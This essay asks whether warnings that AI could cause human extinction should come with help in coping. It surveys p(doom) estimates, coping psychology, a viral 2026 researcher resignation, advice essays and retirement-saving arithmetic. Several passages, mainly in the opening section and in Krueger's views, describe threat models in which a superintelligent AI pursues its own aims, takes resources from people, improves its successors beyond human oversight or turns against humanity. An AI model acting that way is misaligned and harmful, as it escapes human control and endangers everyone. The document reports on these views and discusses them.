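# Should warnings that AI could cause human extinction come with help in coping?

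## Extinction warnings and the question of how to live with them

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent figures in 2023, that asks the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For years such warnings circulated mainly among specialists, but in September 2026 they reached a mass audience. A side issue among researchers then became a public dispute over whether people who give such warnings should also help their listeners live with them.

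### The danger and the numbers people put on it

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction requires only that the AI be indifferent to people, not malicious. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their aims line by line, and they have no sure way to check what aims the training has produced. Suppose they one day train a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human being, and its aims differ somewhat from the ones they intended. Almost any aim would give the system a use for energy, materials and computers, which people also depend on. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this danger, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once made much the same point in a blog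 post. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his line that the more likely danger is an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way".

Researchers also worry about other routes to extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes how people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and how AI systems could improve their successors faster than anyone can follow. Skeptics reject various steps of the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that a machine can be very intelligent without any built-in drive to preserve itself. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts said no.

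People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun below 0.01%, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20%, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

Lists like that favor people who are known for giving an estimate. A broader survey in 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers various questions, including the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. AI Impacts, which ran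 the survey, says in its *FAQ* that four wordings of the question produced medians of 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at the Harvard event in the 2026 paper's title was not a random sample, since they had chosen to hear about AI and extinction. They answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event began, and their mean was 50.5%.

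The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years at 10% or more, and that category is also wider than extinction. Some people estimate the risk on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". That seems right, and a confident estimate of 0.01% is no easier to justify than a high one.

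The same number can also mean different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% may be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave them those odds before takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the public. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, they argue that even 5% should cause extreme alarm, and they complain of colleagues "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties". So researchers had years to get used to these figures before most of the public suddenly heard them.

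### What coping means, and what it does not

Psychological resilience is the ability to keep functioning under stress, or to recover that ability after losing it. It does not mean believing that the danger is small. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing human extinction may sleep well, work and raise children, while someone who puts the chance at 1% may be unable to do any of these. The second person may only be distressed, or may have a disorder, which is a clinical condition that impairs daily life. Advice on coping mostly addresses distress.

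The standard vocabulary of coping comes from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who set out their theory of stress in 1984. In their account, a person first appraises how much harm a situation threatens and then tries to manage it. *Stress and coping in the face of COVID-19*, a study of West African health workers that uses the theory, states that stress results when the threat exceeds the person's ability to cope. Lazarus and Folkman distinguished two kinds of coping effort, and *The Coping Circumplex Model* quotes their descriptions.

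Problem-focused coping means "managing or altering the problem causing the distress". A programmer who reads about extinction risk and retrains to work on AI safety is coping in this way, and so is a voter who writes to a senator about a ban on superintelligence. Emotion-focused coping means "regulating emotional responses to the problem". The same voter does this by no longer reading AI news after dinner and by talking the fear over with a friend, which makes the evening better but doesn't change the probability of extinction.

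Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, in which a person finds value or purpose despite a threat they can neither change nor get used to. An AI safety researcher who expects to fail might still take satisfaction in honest work alongside people worth knowing. Folkman and Judith Moskowitz, in *Positive affect and the other side of coping*, reviewed findings that people under chronic stress have good feelings as well as bad ones, and that the good feelings help them adapt. According to the glossary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education*, finding meaning produces positive emotion, which gives people the strength to go back to working on the problem or on their feelings. If that holds for people worried about AI, comforting them need not make them less likely to act.

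Lumen Learning's *Regulating Stress*, a psychology text for students, counts avoiding or minimizing a problem as emotion-focused coping, along with reinterpreting it "somewhat self-deceptively" while the threat stays the same. By that definition, a person can cope with extinction risk by deciding not to believe in it, though advocates of coping advice do not usually mean this.

It helps to separate the messages by what the speaker claims about the danger.

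A coping message is advice on how to live with a danger, from someone who fully accepts the warning about it. One example is "AI may well kill us all, and here is how I keep working and enjoying my family while that is true."

Reassurance means telling people that the danger is small, absent or under control, as in "The companies have good safeguards, so you don't need to lose sleep over this." It may well reduce distress too, but it does so by lowering the listener's estimate of the risk, which leaves the listener mistaken if the original estimate was right.

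People who call for societal resilience want hospitals, power grids, governments and communities to be able to absorb a shock and recover. Someone who says that every hospital needs backup power and paper records because an AI-driven cyberattack could take down the grid for weeks is treating the danger as real but survivable. The advice may be excellent for that kind of disaster, but it would be of little use after extinction, though strong institutions might stop a smaller disaster from growing into a larger one.

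In practice, coping messages can be hard to tell from reassurance, because listeners often have only the advice to go on. "Put the phone down and enjoy your weekend" is a coping message if the speaker has just put the risk of extinction at 20%, but reassurance if the speaker thinks the whole subject is science fiction.

### From a forum post to 169 million views

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The title was an April Fool's joke, and MIRI had adopted no such policy, but the pessimism was sincere. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend) is extremely hard and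 nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On this reading, the right goal is therefore to maximize the log odds of survival by adopting the mindset of "dying with dignity".

The proposal measures progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On this scale, going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. A researcher who expects to fail can still make large progress by this measure, and so can find the work worth doing without believing it will succeed. In Folkman's terms, this is meaning-focused coping that supports problem-focused coping.

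Ladish was willing to grant the premises but still disliked the mindset. It sounded "demotivating and depressing" to him, and so unlikely to help him improve the odds, though he acknowledged that other people's minds work differently. He proposed an attitude borrowed from card players, who when behind play as if the card they need is still to come. The two men set aside the size of the danger and argued about which attitude keeps a person useful. A first wave of essays on coping followed in 2022 and 2023. Nearly everyone in that conversation had chosen the subject for themselves.

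Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that executives tone this down for the press but admit to more fear in private.

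Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

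Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's case does not fit that theory well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He also called the word doom "kind of silly" and pointed out that serious leaders in the industry are on record as expecting the potential for human extinction.

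The posts spread much faster than any earlier resignation had. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that they reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted 142 million views on X after about 36 hours, and by September 13 the first post alone had 169 million, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. The number of people was presumably smaller, since one person can view a post several times. Still, Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. On television, CBS News carried an interview with Coxon in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026). In an interview with CNN, Amodei sided with Coxon on more points than he disputed.

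The blogger paddo thinks this resignation drew more attention than others because colleagues with a reputation to lose confirmed the claim in their replies, and one of them put a number on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more weight on timing. Americans had turned against data centers over the preceding months, so they were ready to hear the worst about AI. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence of how large the danger is, but they do show how many people might now be living with the thought of it.

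It was less clear what those people were supposed to do. Coxon's proposed remedy, possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable, was for governments and companies to carry out. A reporter at Fortune (2026) described getting a message from a friend who covers arts and culture, asking about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The reporter thought everyone should be asking the same thing. Reports of distress soon followed.

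### Who hears the warning, and what should come with it

The warning now has at least three audiences, and advice that suits one may not suit another. People who work on AI risk know the arguments, and many can act on them in their jobs. They are the most likely to have what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it. Adults in the general public mostly lack that belief. They can vote, protest, or write to a representative, but for most of them the warning was a fear appeal (a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do) with no obvious next step. Children have even less power, and they depend on adults to tell them how frightened to be.

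There are three main positions on whether extinction warnings should come with help in coping. Advocates of such help think that anyone who tells people they may all die should also help them bear it, partly out of kindness and partly because people who can function are better able to do something about the danger. Critics answer that calm advice on living with a threat makes it seem tolerable, which weakens the pressure to remove it. A third group holds that the warnings themselves do the harm, though they are meant to help, and that the solution is to stop frightening people.

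## The case for joining warnings with help in coping

Most advocates of coping help have written advice and seldom argue for such help in general terms. Much of the advice dates from the year after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) began collecting it for LessWrong readers in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* in the same month as that post, and expanded the collection in April 2023. They describe "being okay" as a decision to go on living while facing the problem, "with internal stability and rationality intact". Comfort that depends on doubting the danger would not fit that description. They still included a couple of essays that come closer to reassurance, arguing that the danger is smaller than many readers think.

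### Why frightened people might need help

The simplest argument appeals to a duty of care. Anyone who convinces a stranger that they and their children may soon die has changed that stranger's life, usually without being asked to. One reader of Gretta Duleba's essay *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) commented that they were "still not okay" after finishing it, envied their wife, who had never heard of these beliefs, and resented "certain MIRI founders and their declarations of defeat". If warnings do this to people, those who give them seem to owe listeners more than the facts. A doctor who delivers a terminal diagnosis has a similar duty, whether or not the patient goes on to do anything useful. Duncan Sabien wrote the companion essay, *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), for people who seemed to him to have "zero options".

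Caring for someone can also mean not raising a painful subject. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) says he would not lie to a dying grandmother who asked whether there is a heaven, but he thinks it would be cruel to bring it up if she hadn't asked. With AI too, he considers whether the person would want to know. That test works in a conversation, but it is not much use to someone whose post reaches 100 million people, most of whom never chose to hear the warning. Help afterward may be all the speaker can offer them.

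Advocates also think that frightened people wear themselves out. Scammell and DivineMango summarize an essay by Anna Salamon on when it makes sense to do more now at the expense of later. Someone with a deadline tomorrow can skip a night's sleep and catch up at the weekend. Salamon agrees that AI is an emergency, but thinks most people would not achieve more by exhausting themselves now than by working at a pace they can keep up. A researcher who works 80 hours a week for one year and then quits works fewer hours in total than one who works 40 hours a week for three years. Political campaigns have the same problem, since protests usually start small and grow through years of dull cooperation, which constantly alarmed people find hard to tolerate.

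The burnout argument is weaker the sooner people expect superintelligence to arrive. If next year is the decisive one, working at an unsustainable pace makes sense. But few people can be sure of that, and someone who planned to keep up that pace for three years will struggle if the work continues into a fourth.

Panic may also impair judgment. The EA Forum post *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who drop a project that might not reach its peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat their median forecast as a deadline, but half of the probability lies after that date, and a project can do some good before it is finished. Mowshowitz worries about more serious harm, because he thinks people who go into AI to help will by default make the systems more capable and so make the situation worse.

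Fear can distort forecasts. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) notices that depression makes every prediction darker. Ruby also feels a pull toward certainty, because a settled belief in doom can be easier to live with than a real chance of escape and makes bad news hurt less. If that is common, some very high estimates of p(doom) may partly reflect how their holders feel. Helping these people cope would then also make their warnings more accurate.

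The last argument concerns the choices people make about their own lives. Mowshowitz thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or even a month, but "Years, not so much". He points to Cate Hall, who had publicly admitted to being very wrong in an earlier episode of this kind, and to dozens of similar cases that Astrid Wilde reported. Mowshowitz saw some of this himself, and he believes the people involved got their confidence largely from one another. When the future they expected did not arrive, they had to live with the consequences of their choices.

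### What the essays tell people to do

Sabien starts with fabricated options, his term for things a person believes they could have done but never could. Someone who blames himself for not solving alignment is grieving a choice he never had. The next step is to look at one's victory condition, meaning whatever has to happen before one can feel all right. Sabien used to tell middle school students not to wait for their parents to admit to being unfair, because a stubborn parent might never do it. The students could pick a different benchmark, and were often surprised that they were allowed to.

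He also thinks good years count even if they end badly. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly two decades before the Taliban returned, and those years were still better than the alternative. Finally, he draws on a theory that people feel all right only if they have a plan and expect it to succeed. People whose plans require being alive in thirty years can't expect them to succeed once they expect an AI catastrophe.

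So Sabien replaces the plan with an idea of himself as someone who does the best he can with what he has. His victory condition becomes "I did the best that I could throughout", and nobody can take that away from him, although he thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. The loss would still be enormous, but he says it "can't quite cut at the core of you".

This looks a little like moving the goalposts, and Logan Strohl objected in the comments that it came uncomfortably close to self-deception. Strohl compared it to a thought experiment from the philosopher Kierkegaard about a man whose love can never be returned. Kierkegaard's "knight of infinite resignation" gives up any expectation of having the person he loves, but goes on loving, without persuading himself that he wanted something else. Sabien eventually replied, "I think I'm actually just wrong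 here", and added the exchange to the essay. The correction improves the method, because it lets a person judge himself by his effort without wanting any less for everyone to live.

Duleba, who counsels people about relationships and sex, begins by sorting problems into those a person can control and those they can't. Extinction is mostly the second kind, even for a leading AI researcher, since nobody will prevent it alone. For problems of that kind she recommends grieving, and she describes how she does it. She pictures the future she used to expect, including what she loved about it, and reminds herself that it was only a prediction. Then she pictures the future she now expects and notices the differences, a few of which may be a relief. Anger, fear and despair build up and subside. Afterward she stretches, drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her day. She repeats this over time,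 because one session is rarely enough for a loss of that size.

The rest of her advice is about the first pile. She tells readers to pick goals that are achievable but a bit of a stretch, to notice the good hours, and to avoid isolation. She also tells them to mix work and play from now on, because a payoff decades away may never come. She calls this "More Grasshopper, Less Ant", after the fable in which only the ant stores food for the winter.

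Mowshowitz says less about feelings. He mainly argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone with a very high p(doom). A normal future might still happen, and being unprepared for it is stressful in the meantime, worries the people who love you, and makes it hard to admit a mistake once you have too much to lose by doing so. He would therefore have children, start a business and keep saving, but he would not run up debts on the assumption that nobody will be around to collect them.

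In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky answers a question journalists had asked him for years about how he copes with the prospect of the world ending. As a fiction writer, he considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he declines to play that character. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He recalls someone who believed they were close to building a human-level AI and who, after meeting him, began to agonize over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because the person had found another way to make the story about themselves.

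His third method is to decide to stay sane, which he explains with the example of getting out of bed. While lying there, he notices what feels like a prediction that he will stay put. He replaces it with an image of himself getting up, and a few seconds later he gets up. He regards the image as a plan that feels like a prediction, so he is not lying to himself about the odds. He likewise refuses to tell himself that falling apart would be the natural response to bad news about AI, since people sometimes do things because they expected to.

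### Accepting the outcome, or only the feelings

These writers disagree about what a person should accept. Duleba asks her readers to accept that the future is unfolding badly and that they have little power over it, though she also thinks it is too soon to give up. Ruby accepts only the emotions. In Ruby's view, dread and sadness are tolerable however long they last, but the response to the situation that causes them should be "reality sucks, let's change it". Ruby borrows this approach from acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy that teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value.

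In 1948 C.S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible and human things, such as teaching, bathing the children and playing darts. His advice is meaning-focused coping, and Scammell and DivineMango quote it as an emotional capstone to their section on living with the danger. Soares has turned it into problem-focused coping. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes his version: "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Soares thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but he also said, "I don't think it's inevitable", and he does everything he can to stop it.

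They also disagree about how much to think about the danger. Ruby thinks almost everyone spends too little time on it, and has chosen to be what the guide calls a Looker, despite some personal downsides. Ruby thinks that correctly believing in doom but never thinking about it is hardly better than not believing in it. Mowshowitz is more forgiving of people who keep the subject separate from the rest of their lives. He thinks they lose something but avoid worse outcomes, such as ruined finances and bouts of despair. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends that some people know roughly 90% less about the debate over dates than they do now, and Duleba gives her readers permission to work on something completely unrelated.

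Both sides seem right about different people. An alignment researcher or a campaigner needs to know how the danger is changing to choose what to do next, but a nurse who has already written to her senator gains little from another evening of forecasts. The most common mistake may be to recommend that everyone follow the forecasts as closely as a full-time researcher needs to.

### Whether to keep saving for retirement

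In the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher at a London party told the blogger Tobes that nobody at the researcher's workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it (*No one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes 2024). Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut back on pension contributions too. The following spring, a friend asked Tobes for a probability of doom, and Tobes answered "maybe like 20%".

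Suppose a 35-year-old puts a 20% chance on an AI catastrophe within ten years. She plans to retire at 65, and in a world without AI she would save $500 a month. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. The rule uses transformative AI instead of catastrophe because savings would also stop mattering if AI made everyone extremely rich.

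Her answer therefore depends on the 20%, on whether the danger passes after ten years, and on how likely she thinks the good outcome is.

| What she believes | Chance she will need the money | Monthly saving under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk over the next ten years, none afterward | 80% | $400 |
| 20% risk in each of the three decades before she retires | 51% | $256 |
| 20% risk over the next ten years, plus a 30% chance that AI makes everyone rich | 50% | $250 |
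| 50% risk in each of the three decades | 12.5% | $63 |

At 20% she should perhaps save less, but she should not stop. The rule never tells anyone to stop completely unless they are certain, so finding the point at which even the first dollar is a waste takes a different calculation. Assume that her investments grow by 3% a year after inflation, which turns $1 into about $2.43 over thirty years. Assume also that without savings she would live on a state pension worth half of what she spends now. Economists often suppose that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much to spend. Saving the first dollar is then worthwhile if

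chance of needing the money × 2.43 × 2 > 1

which is true whenever that chance is above about 21%. She should stop saving only if she thinks there is at least a 79% chance that AI will make the money useless before she is 65. If the risk is the same in every decade, that works out to about 41% per decade.

Other assumptions change the threshold considerably. If her employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, it rises to about 90%, or 53% per decade. If she cares 3% less about her older self for each year into the future, that cancels out the investment growth, and she should stop saving at 50%. A 20% risk in each of three decades would then fall just below the threshold, so she would keep saving.

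Retirement money is also easier to get at than people think. Jeff Kaufman (2024) notes in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that Americans with a Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded from taxed income, can often take out their own contributions early by moving them to another type of account. Mowshowitz says that emptying a retirement account takes about a week and costs 10% of the funds, plus taxes. A reply in the LessWrong thread *Rational retirement plans* suggests that someone who expects AI soon might also want savings so that they can quit their job and work on alignment for a few years. Denkenberger adds that anyone who expects AI to take their job soon has more reason to save.

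By September 2026 the question had spread well beyond AI researchers. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), in The Irish Times, asked whether readers should still invest in a pension. At 10%, they clearly should. In November, Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) put the question to LessWrong. One commenter replied that even with an 80% chance of being dead in two years, a person still needs a plan for the other 20%. With the numbers used here, saving stops being worthwhile at almost exactly that level of risk.

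Some people who work on AI risk have stopped saving for retirement anyway. Soares still has the 401(k) he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for ten years, and Gioino reports that Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have another decade. Under the example's assumptions, he should keep saving something if that risk lasted for only one decade. If it stayed that high until he retired, he should stop, unless an employer matched his contributions. So his choice is defensible given his beliefs, though it would be a bad one for someone who put the risk at 20%. He also has some savings, and he has already lived through the ten years in which he didn't add to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money every year than the year before, according to a Business Insider report that the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) republished in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*.

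These stories get attention because they are unusual. When Tobes's story appeared on the EA Forum, several commenters said they did pay into their pensions, and one joked that people who reduce catastrophic risks can treat the money as a performance bonus. Another forum user wrote in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* that they still save but spend more on quality of life and throw more parties. Based on the arithmetic, that is roughly what a moderately worried person should do.

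Nuclear strategists made the same bet in the late 1950s. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg's recollection of working at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military on nuclear war. Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, turned down a very generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live to collect it. Ellsberg lived to write about it decades later. One lucky outcome doesn't prove that he had the odds wrong, and Mowshowitz thinks the decision may not have been so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. But it does show that well-informed people can sincerely believe in a danger, act on that belief, and still live long enough to need a pension.

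Education is an easier case because the payoff comes sooner. With a 20% risk spread evenly over ten years, a student starting a four-year degree has about a 91% chance of reaching graduation without a catastrophe. The risk that AI will make the degree less valuable is probably a bigger consideration. In 2023, Mowshowitz advised people to take AI into account when choosing a new career but not to quit their existing jobs yet, and he favored learning to code. He admitted that earlier predictions about which jobs AI would replace had all looked wrong, and his own advice on coding may look wrong now too.

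People don't always quit out of despair. In 2021 a PhD student in machine learning told Tobes that he was horrified by AI and that everyone in his lab dismissed it as science fiction, which made him feel "really lonely and a bit crazy". A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. Leaving may have helped because it ended his isolation.

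### Whether calm people can teach frightened ones

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the essays help anyone. People write about how they cope only if they are coping, so these writers may have been unusually steady to begin with, and their advice might describe their temperament more than any method. Yudkowsky largely agrees. He expects almost nobody to be able to reproduce what he does, and near the end he tells readers, "Probably you cannot just go do those three things." He published his essay only because Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, asked him to.

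He offers the essay as an example instead, to show that staying sane is possible and that other people might find their own way to do it. He calls sanity a "skill issue", meaning that people who lack the skill can hope to learn it and need not feel bad about lacking it now. He makes an exception for illness, because if the brain is underproducing a neurotransmitter, medication will probably work better than clearer thinking.

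Kaj Sotala replied that this misses the problem many people have. They have built their lives around leaving a mark on the world, and if there will be no world to leave it on, they no longer know what a sane response would be. They aren't tempted to behave dramatically, and telling them not to go mad doesn't tell them what to do next. Sabien's essay handles this better because it gives them a plan that can still succeed.

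Arnold, on the other hand, reported that the advice had worked for him. He had noticed himself drifting into melodrama about extinction, and it helped to hear that he could choose not to. This is weak evidence, since he had asked for the essay and already knew its author's work well. Still, some of the advice helped him even though his temperament differed from the author's.

Some of the advice comes from people who aren't calm themselves. Duleba has three children, and when she looks directly at the thought that their lives might be cut short, she "can barely breathe". She doesn't claim to have solved the problem even for herself. When the reader who was still not okay announced a plan to leave LessWrong for good, she told the reader to do whatever self-care required, instead of prescribing more grieving. She also advised finding someone to talk to who already knew about the danger and was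 perhaps further along in accepting it. Scammell and DivineMango start from the fact that readers differ, and warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. They also say that anyone who fears they are in a mental health crisis should see a professional.

The coping methods most likely to work for other people are probably those the writer didn't invent. A person can practice making room for a painful feeling without sharing Yudkowsky's distaste for clichés, and therapists teach that skill to people in serious distress. Researchers have also tested such therapies in trials, which are better evidence than comments under an essay. Ruby, who relies on these techniques, recommends a stronger method, exposure and response prevention, for readers who can think of nothing but doom. In it, a person deliberately faces the thoughts that frighten them and resists the urge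 to make the fear go away.

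## The case that coping advice makes the danger look smaller

In January 2026, David Krueger answered a questionnaire about how people should adapt to AI. Krueger is an AI safety researcher and professor at the University of Montreal's Mila lab, and he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to help society confront AI's risks. According to the podcast For Humanity, he also had a role in the 2023 statement on extinction. Asked which new coping strategies were important to teach, Krueger (2026) began by objecting that the questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans".

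He expects AI to overtake human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless the world changes course. Humanity could then lose all control and go extinct, either suddenly, because an AI system turns against people, or gradually. He thinks this "could be more likely than not", and that preventing it should come before everything else, since "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He mainly wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He writes that other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

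Krueger objects that people can adapt only if they survive. Other critics complain that coping advice shifts the burden from companies and governments to individuals, that a calm messenger makes the danger seem less serious, or that comfort removes the pressure to act. Someone can accept any one of these complaints and reject the rest, and some are stronger than others.

### What Elon University meant by resilience

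*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the results of a questionnaire from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. The center invited more than 4,000 experts to take part between December 26, 2025 and February 12, 2026. Only 386 answered any of it, and 251 answered the open-ended question. The report calls this a non-scientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. Of those people, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 45% thought humans would be "a little" or "not at all" resilient when it did.

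Anderson and Rainie use "resilience" broadly. They asked about emotional capacities and coping strategies, which belong to psychological resilience, but also about "systems resilience", which is closer to societal resilience. Rainie had mainly been curious about individuals, and in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), he calls it a major surprise that the experts insisted on starting with institutions. Most of them thought personal grit would not be enough. They also wanted schools to teach "existential literacy", which would help people keep their judgment and sense of purpose as AI spreads.

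Few of them were thinking about extinction. Anderson told Elon University that the central risk they described "is not a single catastrophic AI event". They feared that people would gradually find it harder to question decisions made with AI, or even to notice what had changed. Some were cheerful, including the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, who predicted "our finest moment" and praised humanity's "remarkable coping capabilities". Others were not. The computer scientist Srinivasan Ramani called AI the surest way to a global catastrophe that humanity has invented so far.

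So Krueger read the questionnaire correctly. But most of the other respondents were giving advice about a danger that people would live through, while Duleba and Sabien wrote about coping with the threat of extinction. An argument against the questionnaire therefore does not automatically count against their essays.

### Resilience needs survivors

Krueger's claim about resilience, taken literally, applies only to futures in which everyone dies. If he puts the chance of extinction at 60%, which is one way to read "more likely than not", stronger hospitals and courts would still be useful in the other 40% of cases. They would be worth less than half as much as in a safe world, but they would be far from meaningless.

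His argument about priorities is stronger. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, and very few programs to prepare for smaller disasters could match that. If a government has to choose between seriously attempting a ban and offering a course in existential literacy, it should attempt the ban.

There will often be no need to choose between preventing harm and building resilience. Anderson and Rainie include under resilience several measures meant to stop harm from happening, such as international treaties, enforceable "red lines" and independent safety audits before deployment, which respondents wanted from governments. Severin Field, a doctoral student who has written research papers with Krueger, shares some of Krueger's fears but evidently not his view of resilience. In an essay in the same collection,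 Field (2026) asks readers to take seriously the possibility that humans fall so far behind AI that they lose out through natural selection, but he still recommends keeping wide margins for error and building up the capacity to adapt.

The argument is much weaker against psychological resilience. A father who can't sleep for worry about AI benefits from sleeping tonight, whatever happens in 2035. His relief matters even if extinction comes later, just as pain relief matters for a dying patient. Krueger's own plan also depends on people who can function. For Humanity reports that he thinks there are less than five years left to change course, and an international ban would need campaigners, diplomats and civil servants who can work on it throughout that time.

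### Who has to do the adapting

Several respondents to the Elon questionnaire disliked the idea of individual resilience for a different reason. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), Alison Poltock, a co-founder of AI Commons, writes that resilience "cannot be reduced to personal 'grit' or mindfulness". The law professor Fernando Barrio thinks it must become "institutional, legal and collective, or it will remain fragile and deeply unequal". Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out that individuals can't realistically find the errors in complex systems on their own, and wants courts and regulators to do it.

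Another essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center makes the point using contestability, the ability to appeal an important decision made with AI and get it corrected. Without it, the author expects society to "teach people resignation rather than resilience". For example, a bank might turn down a woman's loan because of a faulty model. She may feel better if a counselor teaches her to be calm, but the bank has no reason to fix the model unless she can appeal.

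The same reasoning applies even more clearly to extinction. The woman could at least try another bank, but nobody can personally adapt to extinction, and a few governments and companies hold most of the power to prevent it. Advice that treats fear of AI as a private problem of stress management therefore leaves out the people responsible for the danger.

This complaint is most persuasive when the adviser works for one of those companies. Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI. Around New Year 2026, he wrote *You will be OK*, a post for young LessWrong readers whose fears about the future had worried him. He advises anyone who faces a probability X of doom beyond their control to "focus on the 1-X fraction of the probability space". Someone who puts the risk at 20% would plan for the other 80% and spend little time on the 20%.

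A commenter who works at MIRI told Barak that his advice might be kind coming from a trusted older friend, but that Barak was making millions from what could be humanity's biggest mistake. Another, who was young and felt adrift, compared him to a man on a hill who sees a tsunami approaching and assures people on the beach that they will be fine. Barak answered that there is no hill when the danger is extinction, and that he was standing on "a 2 inch mound of sand" at best. He is right about extinction, but the commenter was also worried about jobs, and Barak's savings and seniority would protect him if jobs were lost.

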